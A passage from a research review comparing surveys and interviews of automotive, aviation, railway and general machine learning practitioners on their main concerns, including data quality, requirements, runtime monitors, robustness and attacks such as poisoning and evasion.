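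Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and followed a guide with open questions. The researchers sorted the statements into 17 challenges in six groups:

- **Data selection:** teams lacked guidelines for choosing training data and for deciding when they had enough.
- **Design domain:** the conditions in which the system would operate were unclear.
- **Runtime checks:** nobody knew which measurements should trigger a monitor, or at what values.
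- **Explainability:** engineers could not see inside the model or predict how it would fail.
- **Overhead:** monitors used computing power and time that small onboard computers could not spare.
- **Safety standards:** existing standards gave little guidance on software that is wrong some of the time.

Six of the ten interviewees said they lacked requirements for variety in the data or criteria for its completeness. A function developer recalled an instruction to collect images in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another interviewee wanted to know how many of the images should show darkness, rain or snow. Without these proportions, an engineer can't test whether a dataset meets the requirement.

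Five interviewees found their company's safety standards unhelpful for developing machine learning models. One noted that ISO 26262 does not give acceptable failure rates for software, a concern that participants in the Swedish workshops had also raised.

Like a safety cage, a runtime monitor checks a model while it operates. It can reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If an animal detector finds 95 of every 100 animals and its monitor wrongly blocks 2 percent of those detections, the combined system finds about 93. One interviewee reported this kind of loss but still considered the monitor worthwhile for safety. Another objected that companies were shifting responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when both should share it.

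The interviews also suggest that engineers can mean more than one thing by transparency. One function developer called the neural network a black box because nobody could say why it behaved as it did, and later added that the supplier refused to disclose the details. A contract that gave the customer access to those details might help with the second problem, but better methods for explaining neural networks would not help much.

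Heyn and colleagues connect this secrecy to the problems with monitors and data. Without access to the model, engineers cannot work out how its confidence score relates to its actual performance. A score of 0.9 might mean that the model is right nine times in ten, or much less often in fog. Engineers therefore cannot choose a sensible threshold for the monitor. They also lack a clear performance measure for deciding how varied the training data needs to be. The researchers inferred these links from the interviewees' wording and did not test them, but each step is plausible.

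None of the 17 challenges concerns attacks, but the interviewers asked about training data and monitors, so this is weak evidence of how seriously the ten interviewees took attackers. The study also doesn't rank the challenges, and a complaint such as the lack of a definition for "varied weather" would fit several of the 2017 categories.

### Requirements that fall behind the product

Engineers also have to keep requirements up to date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. The practitioners included engineers, architects and a chief executive. The paper reports 13 companies, but its list of interviewees names 11, including Volvo, Polestar, Scania, Zenseact and Aptiv.

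Requirements debt is the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team postpones fixing. The animal-detection camera shows how this could happen:

1. The team specifies that the car must detect a moose at 80 metres and tests the network with the original camera.
2. A new camera with a wider field of view replaces it, so a moose at the same distance covers fewer pixels.
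3. Developers retrain the network on new images. It now also predicts where the animal will move, but nobody writes down how accurate the prediction must be.
4. Braking engineers start to rely on the prediction, while the test team still tests detection at 80 metres with the old images.
5. An assessor asks for evidence that the current car is safe, and much of the existing evidence describes an earlier one.

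The interviewees said that software updates came faster than teams could verify them and that sensor upgrades required recalibration. An engineering manager at Aptiv said that safety tests once based on Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, now varied by country. A machine learning engineer at Cruise, which developed self-driving cars, accepted that a new version might do worse on some tasks if a more important improvement justified it, a rule that only works if somebody has recorded which tasks matter more.

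Safety, reliability, robustness and cybersecurity were prominent in the interviews. Cybersecurity is one of the paper's 11 headings for qualities of a system other than its functions. The interviewers offered no list of concerns, so participants who spoke about security raised it themselves. A software engineer at Univrses, a Swedish computer vision company, said that security was getting more attention and that someone could manipulate a deep learning model by modifying its weights.

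To change a model's weights, an attacker needs access to the vehicle's software or the supplier's systems, and conventional defences such as access control and signed updates apply. Someone who puts an adversarial sticker on a road sign needs no access to the car. The engineer's remark is therefore good evidence that practitioners think about attacks on models, but not that they are concerned about adversarial examples in particular.

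Saeeda and Abraham coded more than 800 passages but do not report how many interviewees raised each concern. One participant would name robustness and reliability if forced to choose, which is the closest the study comes to a ranking, but this participant was an associate professor at Halmstad University, not a practitioner. The interview guide focused on changing requirements, so the study can't show whether requirements worry engineers more than testing or attacks.

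Its findings agree well with those of Heyn and colleagues and with the 2017 workshops, but the projects are not fully independent. All three drew heavily on people in or around the Swedish vehicle industry, and both interview studies were done by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. Engineers in Detroit, Shanghai or Stuttgart may have the same problems, but they were not interviewed.

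### Aviation professionals judge eight scenarios

The aviation regulator EASA asked a much broader group whether they would accept AI in their working lives. The survey was open for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and had 231 valid respondents (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). EASA sent it to its AI community and advertised it online. Participants had to work in aviation and either work with AI or be affected by it.

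About 80 percent of respondents worked in technical areas of the industry, and 17 percent worked for national aviation authorities. More than three quarters had over ten years' experience. On average, they rated their own knowledge of AI in aviation 3.5 out of 5. The survey covered aviation professionals in general and did not single out those who build or assess machine learning components.

Respondents read eight hypothetical scenarios and scored their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The scenarios ranged from deciding which terminal each airline uses to replacing the work of air traffic controllers. The average over all three scores was 4.4, and acceptance alone averaged 4.34. The overall average was only slightly above neutral, since the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga states.

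Terminal allocation, the scenario least connected to flight safety, had the highest score, 4.88. A scenario in which AI takes over a controller's role had the lowest. Respondents expected that controllers would lose their skills through lack of practice and be unable to recover the situation if the system failed. This is a serious objection to any design that relies on a person as the backup for a learned component, and it is not among the seven challenges in the 2017 survey.

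The survey's summary says that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the detailed results give 171 of 231, or 74 percent. Each person judged eight scenarios, so either figure could be high even if few people rejected any given one. If people judged each scenario independently, a rejection rate of only 16 percent per scenario would lead about three quarters of them to reject at least one. In the scenario on monitoring a pilot's body, 35 percent of those who answered the question on acceptance rejected it.

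In the scenario closest to the animal-detection camera, an AI system monitors a landing approach and estimates how likely it is that the pilot will need a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away for another attempt. Above a threshold, the system sounds a warning and starts the go-around itself, although the pilot can override it. Fifty-nine percent of those who answered had at least some trust that the system would be as safe as manual flying, but only 50 percent leaned towards accepting it, and 34 percent leaned against.

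The survey asked people who rejected a scenario what would change their minds and whether they had other ethical concerns. For the go-around system, 64 people gave answers that the agency divided into 330 separate points:

| Category | Points | Most frequent topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system itself | 109 | Human oversight (49) |
| Effects on people | 93 | Accountability (35) |
| Safety | 33 | Threats to aviation safety (18) |
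| Testing of the AI | 30 | Not broken down |
| Operations | 25 | Landing involves more than the go-around criteria (10) |
| Explainability | 21 | Detailed knowledge of how the system works (10) |
| Outright rejection of AI | 19 | Not broken down |

Many of the objections were about who makes the decision and who takes the blame, which may help explain why acceptance was lower than trust. A pilot can believe the system is as safe as manual flying and still not want it to take over during an approach.

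Respondents had no list of concerns to choose from, so attacks were not offered as an option. For the go-around scenario, system security appears among the examples in the first category, but it was not mentioned often enough to get its own count. In the pilot-monitoring scenario, respondents raised cybersecurity and data security, but misuse of personal data and invasion of privacy were much more prominent. The question about further concerns also asked specifically for ethical ones, which probably discouraged technical answers about attackers.

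Across all eight scenarios, the agency classified 30 percent of the 2,395 points under the AI system itself, 28 percent under negative effects on people, 11 percent under the use of data and 6 percent under risks to aviation safety. The last figure does not measure how many respondents worried about safety, because it is a share of points and one person could raise several. The 64 people who rejected the monitoring scenario raised 580 points, about nine each. The category for AI systems also includes performance and human oversight, which matter largely because of safety. Respondents who accepted a scenario were not asked what worried them about it.

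### Railway staff on automation

*Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) reports interviews with eight people recruited through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. Six had driven trains, and two of those six had also designed routes. The remaining two interviewees were union safety staff. None of the eight was a machine learning engineer. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered the future of the railway, causes of accidents and experiences on the track. At the end, the interviewers asked each person to define railway safety.

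All the participants thought driving a train differed fundamentally from driving a car. A car driver can respond to signals as they appear, but a train driver has to know where the signals, level crossings and stations are long before reaching them. Drivers typically take 13 to 18 months to learn their first route, and weeks or months to learn each later one. A camera system trained to recognise signals would provide only part of that knowledge.

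The interviewees did not want drivers removed and did not think the railway was ready for it. They welcomed technology to assist drivers, especially in reading signs and signals. Recruiting participants through ASLEF, which represents people whose jobs full automation could eliminate, may have strengthened the opposition to removing drivers. But the participants' support for assistance suggests that they did not oppose all new technology.

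Human drivers also set a high standard for a system that reads signals. The paper cites earlier research that found passenger train drivers pass stop signals at a rate of 1 in 43,000. If this means one error per 43,000 approaches to a red signal, a developer would need roughly 129,000 error-free approaches to show with 95 percent confidence that a system is at least as good. This figure comes from a standard rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of error-free trials to get an upper limit on the error rate. The developer might have to restart the count after retraining the model.

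Participants disagreed about what safety is. Drivers described it as getting from one place to another without hitting anyone, while route designers saw it as following the rules. New lines follow guidelines from earlier ones, and the industry updates the guidelines after accidents. Hunter and colleagues point out that this approach is backward-looking and difficult to apply to new technology. The industry has no comparable record of railway accidents involving machine learning on which to base rules for it.

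One of the union safety staff cited the 2020 Stonehaven derailment, in which a train ran over debris from old earthworks, and asked how often anyone inspects a 120-year-old embankment. The drain intended to deal with the problem did not comply with the rules. Hunter and colleagues doubt that anyone could practically have detected the debris early at that location. An accident like this gives railway staff a good reason to put maintenance and organisation ahead of a camera's reliability.

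The topics reported in the paper do not include attacks. The researchers were collecting ideas for their own method for measuring the safety of automated railways, with support from the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and did not ask participants to rank problems with machine learning. The interviews show a good deal about how railway staff understand safety, but they cannot be used to check the engineers' ratings from 2017.

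### Which results can be compared

| Study | People asked | Form of question | Top and bottom concerns | Were attacks an option? | Possible comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perforce, 2025 edition | Over 650 automotive development professionals | Six concerns about AI, apparently ranked | Top: safe decisions by AI. Bottom: quality of AI-written code | Yes, as vulnerabilities and cyberattacks in general | Overall concerns with the 2024 edition, with caution about who answered. The AI ranking cannot be compared with the 2017 ratings, because the lists differ |
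| Perforce, 2026 edition | Over 450 automotive development professionals | Not stated in the announcement | Safety 54%, security 41%; bottom not given | Security was an option | With 2025 only if the question was the same |
| Heyn and colleagues | 10 people, two of them academics | Open interviews on training data and monitors | No ranking | No list offered | Themes with those of Saeeda and Abraham, but not how common they are |
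| Saeeda and Abraham | 13 practitioners and 3 researchers | Open interviews on changing requirements | No ranking | No list offered, but interviewees raised cybersecurity | Themes with those of Heyn and colleagues, but not how common they are |
| Berlenga | 231 aviation professionals | Scores from 1 to 7 for eight scenarios, with open questions for those who rejected one | Highest score: terminal allocation. Lowest: loss of controllers' skills | No list offered; some respondents raised security | Scenarios with one another, but not with rankings of technical problems |
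| Hunter and colleagues | 8 drivers, route designers and union safety staff | Open interviews on safety and automation | No ranking | No list offered | General attitudes only, not priorities among machine learning problems |

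## How machine learning engineers in other industries rank the same problems

Engineers whose products rarely endanger anyone describe many of the same problems as people who build cars and aircraft, but they talk more about data and customers. Robustness ranks first when researchers ask what goes wrong in operation, but much lower when they ask software architects what shapes a system's design. Attacks never rank first, and their position varies a good deal with the question.

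These surveys are an imperfect comparison because most were open to anyone who works with machine learning. Data scientists at banks answered alongside people in health care, transport and defence, whose systems can injure someone. The published results do not separate the two groups, which probably makes the industries look more alike than they are.

### Customers, requirements and data

In an early survey from Japan, *How Do Engineers Perceive Difficulties in Engineering of Machine-Learning Systems?* (2019), Ishikawa and Yoshioka questioned 278 people who had worked on machine learning in practice. According to the summary by Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), respondents found testing software and making decisions with customers especially difficult, and felt that existing methods no longer applied or were immature.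 From a list of possible causes, they most often chose imperfection (no model is right every time), the lack of an oracle (testers have no independent way to know the correct output) and uncertainty about how the finished software would behave.

Kalinowski and colleagues used open questions in their survey because a prepared list can miss problems that nobody thought to include. Between January and April 2022, 188 people in 25 countries completed it. Most were data scientists, project leaders or developers, and most answers came from Europe and South America. Respondents could name up to three problems for each phase of a project.

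| Phase | Answers | Most frequent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem and its requirements | 249 | Grasping the problem and the business; unclear goals |
| Data collection | 246 | Too little data, poor quality, data not available |
| Data preparation | 244 | Poor quality, merging different sources, cleaning |
| Model training | 244 | Choosing an algorithm, tuning it, improving performance |
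| Model evaluation | 157 | Choosing measures of performance, interpreting the results |
| Deployment | 138 | Preparing the infrastructure, connecting to older applications |
| Monitoring | 112 | Having to build tools in-house, choosing what to measure |

Respondents considered understanding the problem both the most important and the most complex phase, and it was the reason they gave most often for a project's failure. When asked which parts of defining requirements were hardest, 67 percent chose managing customers' expectations and 57 percent chose matching requirements to the available data. These answers agree well with the Japanese results. Attacks were not among the most frequent problems in any phase.

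The two groups have somewhat different problems with requirements, though. The automotive interviewees wanted to know how many training images should show rain or darkness. In general industry, engineers often have to find out what the customer wants and whether machine learning can deliver it.

Kalinowski and colleagues also asked which qualities played a major role in respondents' projects. Seventy percent chose data quality, 43 percent model reliability, 41 percent system performance and 38 percent explainability. About 11 percent said their projects did not consider such qualities.

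The paper gives 95 percent confidence intervals less than half a percentage point wide, which is far too narrow for a survey of this size. They seem to measure the uncertainty in the average of 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the same answers, which shrinks as the computer draws more resamples. On another question, 71 percent of 168 respondents said their organisation had no established practices for automating the deployment and upkeep of models. The paper's interval for that figure is 70.7 to 71.1 percent, but the Wilson interval is about 64 to 77 percent. With uncertainty of that size, data quality still clearly leads the other qualities, but reliability, performance and explainability could easily rank in a different order in another sample.

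### Fifty studies compared with the 2017 list

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 papers based on interviews or surveys of practitioners. Forty-three of them reported how many people took part, totaling 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, although some people may have contributed to more than one study. The researchers extracted 520 passages about challenges, sorted them into groups and counted how many papers contributed to each group. They did not count the 2017 survey of safety-critical industries in any group, so the two sets of results do not overlap.

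The seven challenges from 2017 can be matched only loosely to these groups:

| Challenge in 2017 | Closest group in the 50 papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Test specification | Testing and debugging models that have no specification | 19 |
| Requirements specification | Turning vague business goals into measurable targets | 17 |
| Systems engineering | Hidden dependencies and entangled components | 11 |
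| Adversarial attacks | No standard way to assess fairness, security or safety | 9 |
| Robustness | Training data that differs from the data in use | 7 |
| State-space explosion | No group of its own; corner cases come up under testing | – |
| Transparency | No group of its own; explainability comes up under several | – |

Testing and requirements are common complaints in both settings. The lower rows are much less informative. Attacks appear to rank above robustness, but several of the nine papers are about fairness, and some complaints about robustness were counted under testing.

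Five of the seven largest groups in the 50 papers have no obvious counterpart in the 2017 questionnaire: inadequate tools (19 papers), unrealistic expectations (17), data quality (17), late planning for monitoring and change (15), and missing skills (12). Some of these problems affect car makers too. Participants in the Swedish workshops complained about immature tools, and the 2017 respondents might have rated tools or data quality as highly as robustness if the questionnaire had listed them.

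A difference of two or three papers means little, because a study with ten interviewees counts as much as one with several hundred respondents, and researchers who set out to study fairness will naturally report problems with fairness. Nahar and colleagues warn that a challenge may have been present even if a paper does not mention it.

### What shapes the design of a system

Robustness ranked lowest among software architects, who decide how the parts of a system fit together. For *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, Serban and Visser (2021) interviewed ten practitioners and then surveyed 48 people who had helped design systems with learned components. They asked which considerations had driven the main design decisions.

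In Serban and Visser's interviews and survey, scalability (the ability to handle growing amounts of data or numbers of users) and hardware limits were among the leading answers. Privacy and security ranked very low in the survey, and respondents did not consider robustness critical either. This concerned the researchers because policy documents treat these qualities as essential. They suggest, though their survey did not test this, that architects may neglect security because research on it has had little practical use so far, with every defence against adversarial examples broken.

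An architect can care about robustness without choosing a design because of it. If a detector fails in fog, the team may collect more foggy images and keep the same architecture. A system that has to serve ten times as many users usually needs a different architecture, so scalability is a natural answer when architects are asked what drives their design choices.

Regulation may also affect how practitioners rank these problems. None of the ten interviewees reported regulatory restrictions on their projects, even though their employers included medical and transport organisations. A team developing a car's braking function has to produce a safety case whether or not its architects are interested in safety. Adding a safety cage to the animal-detection camera would be an architectural decision made for robustness, and few of the architects in this survey would have had an assessor asking for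 one.

### What newer surveys confirm and change

Robustness returns to the top in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), where Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues asked 30 practitioners about systems in operation. Respondents worked on health and fitness, education, finance and many other kinds of application. From a list of 16 challenges, each person picked five:

- 19 chose silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without any error or warning.
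- 17 chose data unlike the training data, and 17 chose a lack of transparency.
- 15 chose unpredictable output, and 12 chose uncertainty in the model.
- 9 chose adversarial attacks, level with a lack of automation and with monitoring for fairness and bias.

Thirty people cast five votes each, so the average challenge received just over nine of the 150 votes. Attacks were an average concern on this list, and silent failure received about twice as many votes. The gap between attacks and unfamiliar data is less certain, because a gap of at least eight votes would come up by chance about 8 times in 100 if people's choices of the two were unrelated.

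The same respondents also rated possible features of a protective layer around a model. Although fewer than a third of them put attacks in their top five, 77 percent agreed that detecting attacks and other security violations was important, close to the 83 percent for detecting drift, a gradual change in the data. The ratings from 2017 could have hidden a similar difference. The researchers were seeking opinions on their own protective layer, which included attack detection, and that may have encouraged agreement.

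Engineers outside safety-critical industries can sometimes accept failures and learn from them. Nineteen of the 30 engineers relied on user feedback to find out that a model was not working properly, and fewer used monitoring tools. Twenty-one considered retraining an appropriate response when a model went wrong. A shopping application can work like this, but a car maker cannot wait for drivers to report a moose that the model missed, and it has to revalidate every retrained model.

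A larger survey found similar problems. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, more than a third of them in Pakistan. Seventy percent had encountered problems in operation. Of the problems they described, 38 percent involved poor model performance, 25 percent slow responses, 14 percent infrastructure, 11 percent security and privacy violations, and 8 percent fairness violations.

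The causes of poor performance included changes in the data and cases the model had never seen. Both belong under robustness in the 2017 sense, so robustness also ranks high outside safety-critical work. Slow responses and overloaded servers had no obvious place on the 2017 list, except perhaps under systems engineering. Respondents also mentioned new causes, including inconsistent answers from large language models and dependence on another company's potentially unreliable models.

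The most recent of these surveys, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality in Light of EU Regulatory Requirements* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), deals only with data. It is based on answers from 185 people in 24 EU countries, recruited from November 2024 onward. Forty-three percent reported missing values as a challenge, 41 percent a lack of documentation, 37 percent privacy, 33 percent incorrect values and 30 percent bias. The top two differ by only four people, so their order means little.

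Wang and colleagues confirm that data quality remains a problem, but their survey could not have shown whether data worries practitioners more than testing or attacks, because they built the answer options from aspects of data quality that also appear in EU law. Privacy was a common concern among respondents, whereas the architects in 2021 gave it little weight. Attitudes may have changed, but people who handle data every day would probably have mentioned privacy more often than architects even in 2021.

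### Why so few practitioners mention safety

Nahar and colleagues were surprised by how rarely practitioners raised problems beyond the model itself. Eight of the 50 papers reported difficulties with testing whole systems, and five with testing and monitoring in production. Nine reported difficulties with assessing qualities such as fairness, security and safety, and eight reported that organisations gave too little incentive or support for such qualities. Four papers reported both of these last two problems, so 13 of the 50 reported at least one of them.

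They suggest that practitioners may not find these areas difficult, or that most organisations may not be mature enough to have started on them. People who have tried the work should say it is easy if the first explanation is right. If most organisations have not started, they should be doing little testing and monitoring, and complaints should increase once they begin.

The practitioners who did discuss these qualities generally considered them important but said they had no effective way to assess them. Some waited for customers to complain about unfairness, and others assumed that the algorithms would resist attacks on their own. This suggests that the work is not easy, although people who found it easy would have had less reason to mention it.

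There is better evidence that many organisations have barely started monitoring their models. Kalinowski and colleagues found that fewer than half of projects reached operation, and that fewer than 40 percent of models in operation were monitored. Many respondents would therefore have had little experience of monitoring, which may be why they named only 112 problems with it, compared with 249 for requirements. Survey fatigue is another possible reason, because monitoring is the last phase.

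In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents monitored their systems. The earlier, much lower figure is a share of models rather than people, so the two are not directly comparable. Someone who monitors one model out of five counts as monitoring in the newer survey. By the published percentages, about three quarters of respondents who monitored had encountered problems in operation, against roughly half of those who did not. Monitoring may reveal problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, or people may start monitoring after a bad experience. The group that did not monitor contains only about 20 people, so the difference needs confirming, but it is what one would expect if some respondents reported no problems because they weren't looking for them.

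Developers can also know about a risk and do little about it. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86 who build general software on models trained by others. The study excluded strictly safety-critical fields. Practitioners were generally well aware of possible failures, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially during preparation and model selection. The main obstacle was a lack of concrete guidance. "Not yet begun" therefore describes what many organisations do more accurately than what their developers think.

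Many of these products cannot injure anyone, which is the simplest explanation for the silence about physical safety and one that neither of the two reasons addresses. The wording of the question matters too. When Naveed and colleagues offered a list of things to monitor, safety received 9 percent of the choices, behind only model performance and response time, but it was not a separate theme when respondents described in their own words what had gone wrong.

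To separate the explanations, a survey would have to ask people whose products can cause injury whether they assess safety, and then how hard they find it. The 2017 survey comes closest. Few of its respondents thought their organisation was well prepared, but most of those who rated testing and requirements considered them important, so being unprepared did not stop them from recognising a problem once the questionnaire had named it.

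## What practitioners say about attacks on machine learning

The 2017 survey had a single item for attacks, and 11 of the 49 respondents left it unrated. Later researchers asked practitioners about several kinds of attack separately and found that some kinds worried them much more than others. Most of these practitioners do not appear to build products that can injure people, so their answers are more useful for interpreting the 2017 rating of attacks than for checking it.

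### What an attacker can gain

Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. The main types differ in what the attacker gains:

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Example with the animal-detection camera |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (using adversarial examples) | A wrong output from a model already in use | The car misses a moose, or brakes for a printed pattern |
| Poisoning | A faulty model, because someone tampered with its training data | The detector gets worse at spotting animals in general |
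| Model theft | A working copy of somebody else's model | A competitor gets a detector without paying for the images and training |
| Recovery of private training data | Information about the people or organisations in the data | An outsider learns that the developers trained on footage of a particular driveway |

A backdoor is a variant of poisoning in which the model works normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in its input, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. The two forms of attack on private data are membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs some of that data.

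Only evasion and poisoning make a model give wrong outputs, so they are the direct threats to safety. Theft and privacy attacks harm the model's owner or the people described in the data, although a stolen copy can help an attacker prepare an evasion attack.

### The attacks that worried 28 organisations

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews conducted for Microsoft with 28 organisations, mostly in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. The interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, though sometimes one person held both roles.

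All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important to their business. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. Five said they had a working knowledge of the subject. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protection, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. One security analyst was more concerned about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

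The interviewers then went through 11 attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most:

- 10 chose poisoning.
- 6 chose model theft.
- 4 chose model inversion, 4 chose backdoors and 3 chose membership inference.
- 2 chose adversarial examples.
- Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a sticker on a road sign, or any of the other four attacks.

These choices add up to 29, although each organisation had only one. The paper's list of industries also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice.

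Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abusive messages after Twitter users fed it abuse. They suggest that physical attacks came last because none of the organisations had a physical product like a car or drone. The interviews covered only deliberate attacks, not accidental failures such as distribution shift, so they cannot show whether these organisations worried more about attackers or about robustness.

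### How practitioners picture an attack

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two large multinationals had declined to take part. Participants drew the steps of one of their projects on a digital whiteboard and discussed where threats might arise. The interviewers then described specific attacks, and participants explained how these might affect the project.

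Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary hacking. One, who worked in health care, began by discussing evasion and moved on to which access keys an attacker would need. Another wrote "backdoor" on the drawing, with an arrow to the software packages the project used. Malicious code in a software package is a real threat, but it differs from a backdoor that an attacker plants through training data.

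Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked about them, and six felt unsure about the subject. Seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability. The health care participant who had talked about access keys could not see what anyone would gain from fooling the company's model. Four considered the problem someone else's responsibility, such as a client's or another team's. Participants were much more willing to believe that attackers would steal passwords or break into servers.

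All 13 participants who described a defence mentioned a conventional one, such as encryption or passwords. Eight also mentioned measures that make attacks on a model harder, but they had often adopted these for other reasons. One company, for example, retrained its model on cases where the model had been uncertain, in order to improve accuracy. Bieringer and colleagues count retraining among the measures that can hinder an attacker.

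The same confusion may have affected the 2017 survey, where one developer's comment about attacks was similarly ambiguous. Some respondents may have been thinking of stolen passwords when they rated "adversarial attacks".

### Attacks that practitioners had met

A larger survey asked practitioners whether anyone had actually attacked their systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous answers from 139 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. Twenty-four of them, or 17 percent, had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system at work. The questionnaire asked for a description of the most severe case:

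- Five described an attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described conventional attacks, such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine gave too little detail to classify.

In two of the three evasion reports, image recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. The respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, and if no one did, they were failures of robustness rather than attacks.

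That leaves three reports of deliberate attacks. In one, job applicants had adapted their applications to get past a recruitment system. In another, the respondent wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the most detailed, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

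Three cases among 139 people is about 2 percent. The true figure could be higher, because respondents described only their most severe case and could not report attacks they had failed to notice. In addition, up to 35 of the 139 were academics without industry experience. Half of the respondents thought it unlikely that their AI systems would be attacked in the next 12 months, and 17 percent thought it likely.

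In the questionnaire, the researchers asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their AI work before naming any attack. They counted 52 mentions of data security and data sharing, 35 of conventional security and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Of those 21 mentions, seven were of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model theft.

### Why an attack seems relevant or irrelevant

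Respondents then read a short description of each attack, without its name, and said how relevant it was to their work and why. Two researchers sorted the reasons independently. The numbers below show how often they agreed that a reason was present.

| Attack | Common reasons for calling it relevant | Common reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters in this application (10); it harms the model's performance (9) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14); it does not apply to this use (9); no attacker would bother (8) |
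| Evasion | It harms the model's performance (11); it can happen as an ordinary failure (6) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11); it does not apply to this use (10); no attacker would bother (7) |
| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It does not apply to this use (10); the data are not sensitive (9) |
| Model theft | Loss of intellectual property (8) | It does not apply to this use (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7) |

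Most reasons for dismissing an attack depend on how the company uses its model. One respondent trained a model only on data from the company's own clinical studies, so outsiders had little chance to tamper with the data. Another worked with podcasts stored by several distributors and thought an attacker would have to corrupt the audio at more than one distributor.

The most common argument for dismissing evasion attacks does not hold for a car's camera, because anyone standing beside a road can change what the camera sees, even if the manufacturer keeps outsiders away from its training images. The argument that no attacker would bother could still apply, since a practical joker or vandal has easier ways to cause an accident.

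Some answers also suggest that respondents had misunderstood the attack. Five people considered evasion irrelevant because of the quality or security of their training data, which would be an argument about poisoning. Six who considered it relevant did not see it as a security problem, and one of them suggested overfitting, in which a model follows its training data too closely and does badly on new inputs. Someone with that view could have expressed the same concern in the 2017 survey by rating robustness highly.

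### Whether "adversarial" is too broad a category

A single rating for all attacks is hard to interpret if practitioners worry much more about some than others. Grosse and colleagues found the highest average relevance for poisoning, at 2.37, followed by evasion at 1.99, backdoors at 1.76, and membership inference and model theft at 1.71 each. But all respondents saw the attacks in the same order, and the averages decrease in almost exactly that order. The researchers suspect that respondents were getting tired. The differences among the last four are also small enough to be due to chance.

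The Microsoft interviews provide better evidence that poisoning worries practitioners more than evasion. Ten organisations chose poisoning as their top threat and two chose adversarial examples. If the 12 organisations had been equally likely to choose either, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 100. If backdoors are counted with poisoning and physical adversarial examples with adversarial examples, as their closest variants, the count is 14 to 2.

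Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found a similar order in a very small group. They surveyed 12 professionals and asked the eight with experience of neural networks which attack on these networks seemed most plausible. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose extracting information from the model.

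The order could easily be different among people who build cars. Many of the organisations in the Microsoft study handle customer records or text, and they may collect training data from sources they do not control, whereas a camera on a public road is more exposed to evasion. But the reasons practitioners gave support splitting up the category in any industry. They worried about membership inference because of privacy and model theft because of lost business, concerns that have little to do with injuries.

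The 2017 survey's definition of "adversarial attacks" covered deliberate attempts to make a learned component fail, so it included evasion and poisoning but not theft or loss of privacy. This is still broad enough for the same rating to reflect different concerns. An engineer who would rate poisoning 5 and evasion 3 might give "adversarial attacks" a 4, the most common answer in 2017, and so might an engineer who would rate them the other way round. The first would want checks on data suppliers, and the second would want a camera system that is harder to fool.

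### Whether concern rises with knowledge

Some respondents may also have rated attacks low because they had never heard of them. Grosse and colleagues compared 40 people who had taken a lecture or intensive course on adversarial machine learning with the other 99. The 40 gave all five attacks higher average ratings, and each difference was statistically significant. For evasion, the averages were 2.65 and 1.73. The 15 respondents who worked in IT security were also more concerned than the other respondents about evasion, backdoors and membership inference.

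The questionnaire included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents who had taken a course rated its relevance only slightly higher than other respondents did, and the difference could be due to chance. So they were probably not just rating every attack as relevant.

However, the averages include people who answered "I don't know" or "I don't understand" instead of giving a rating, and the paper does not state what number it assigned to those answers. The made-up attack had an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 1.85. A four-point scale starting at zero or one could not produce that combination, so some answers must have counted as negative numbers.

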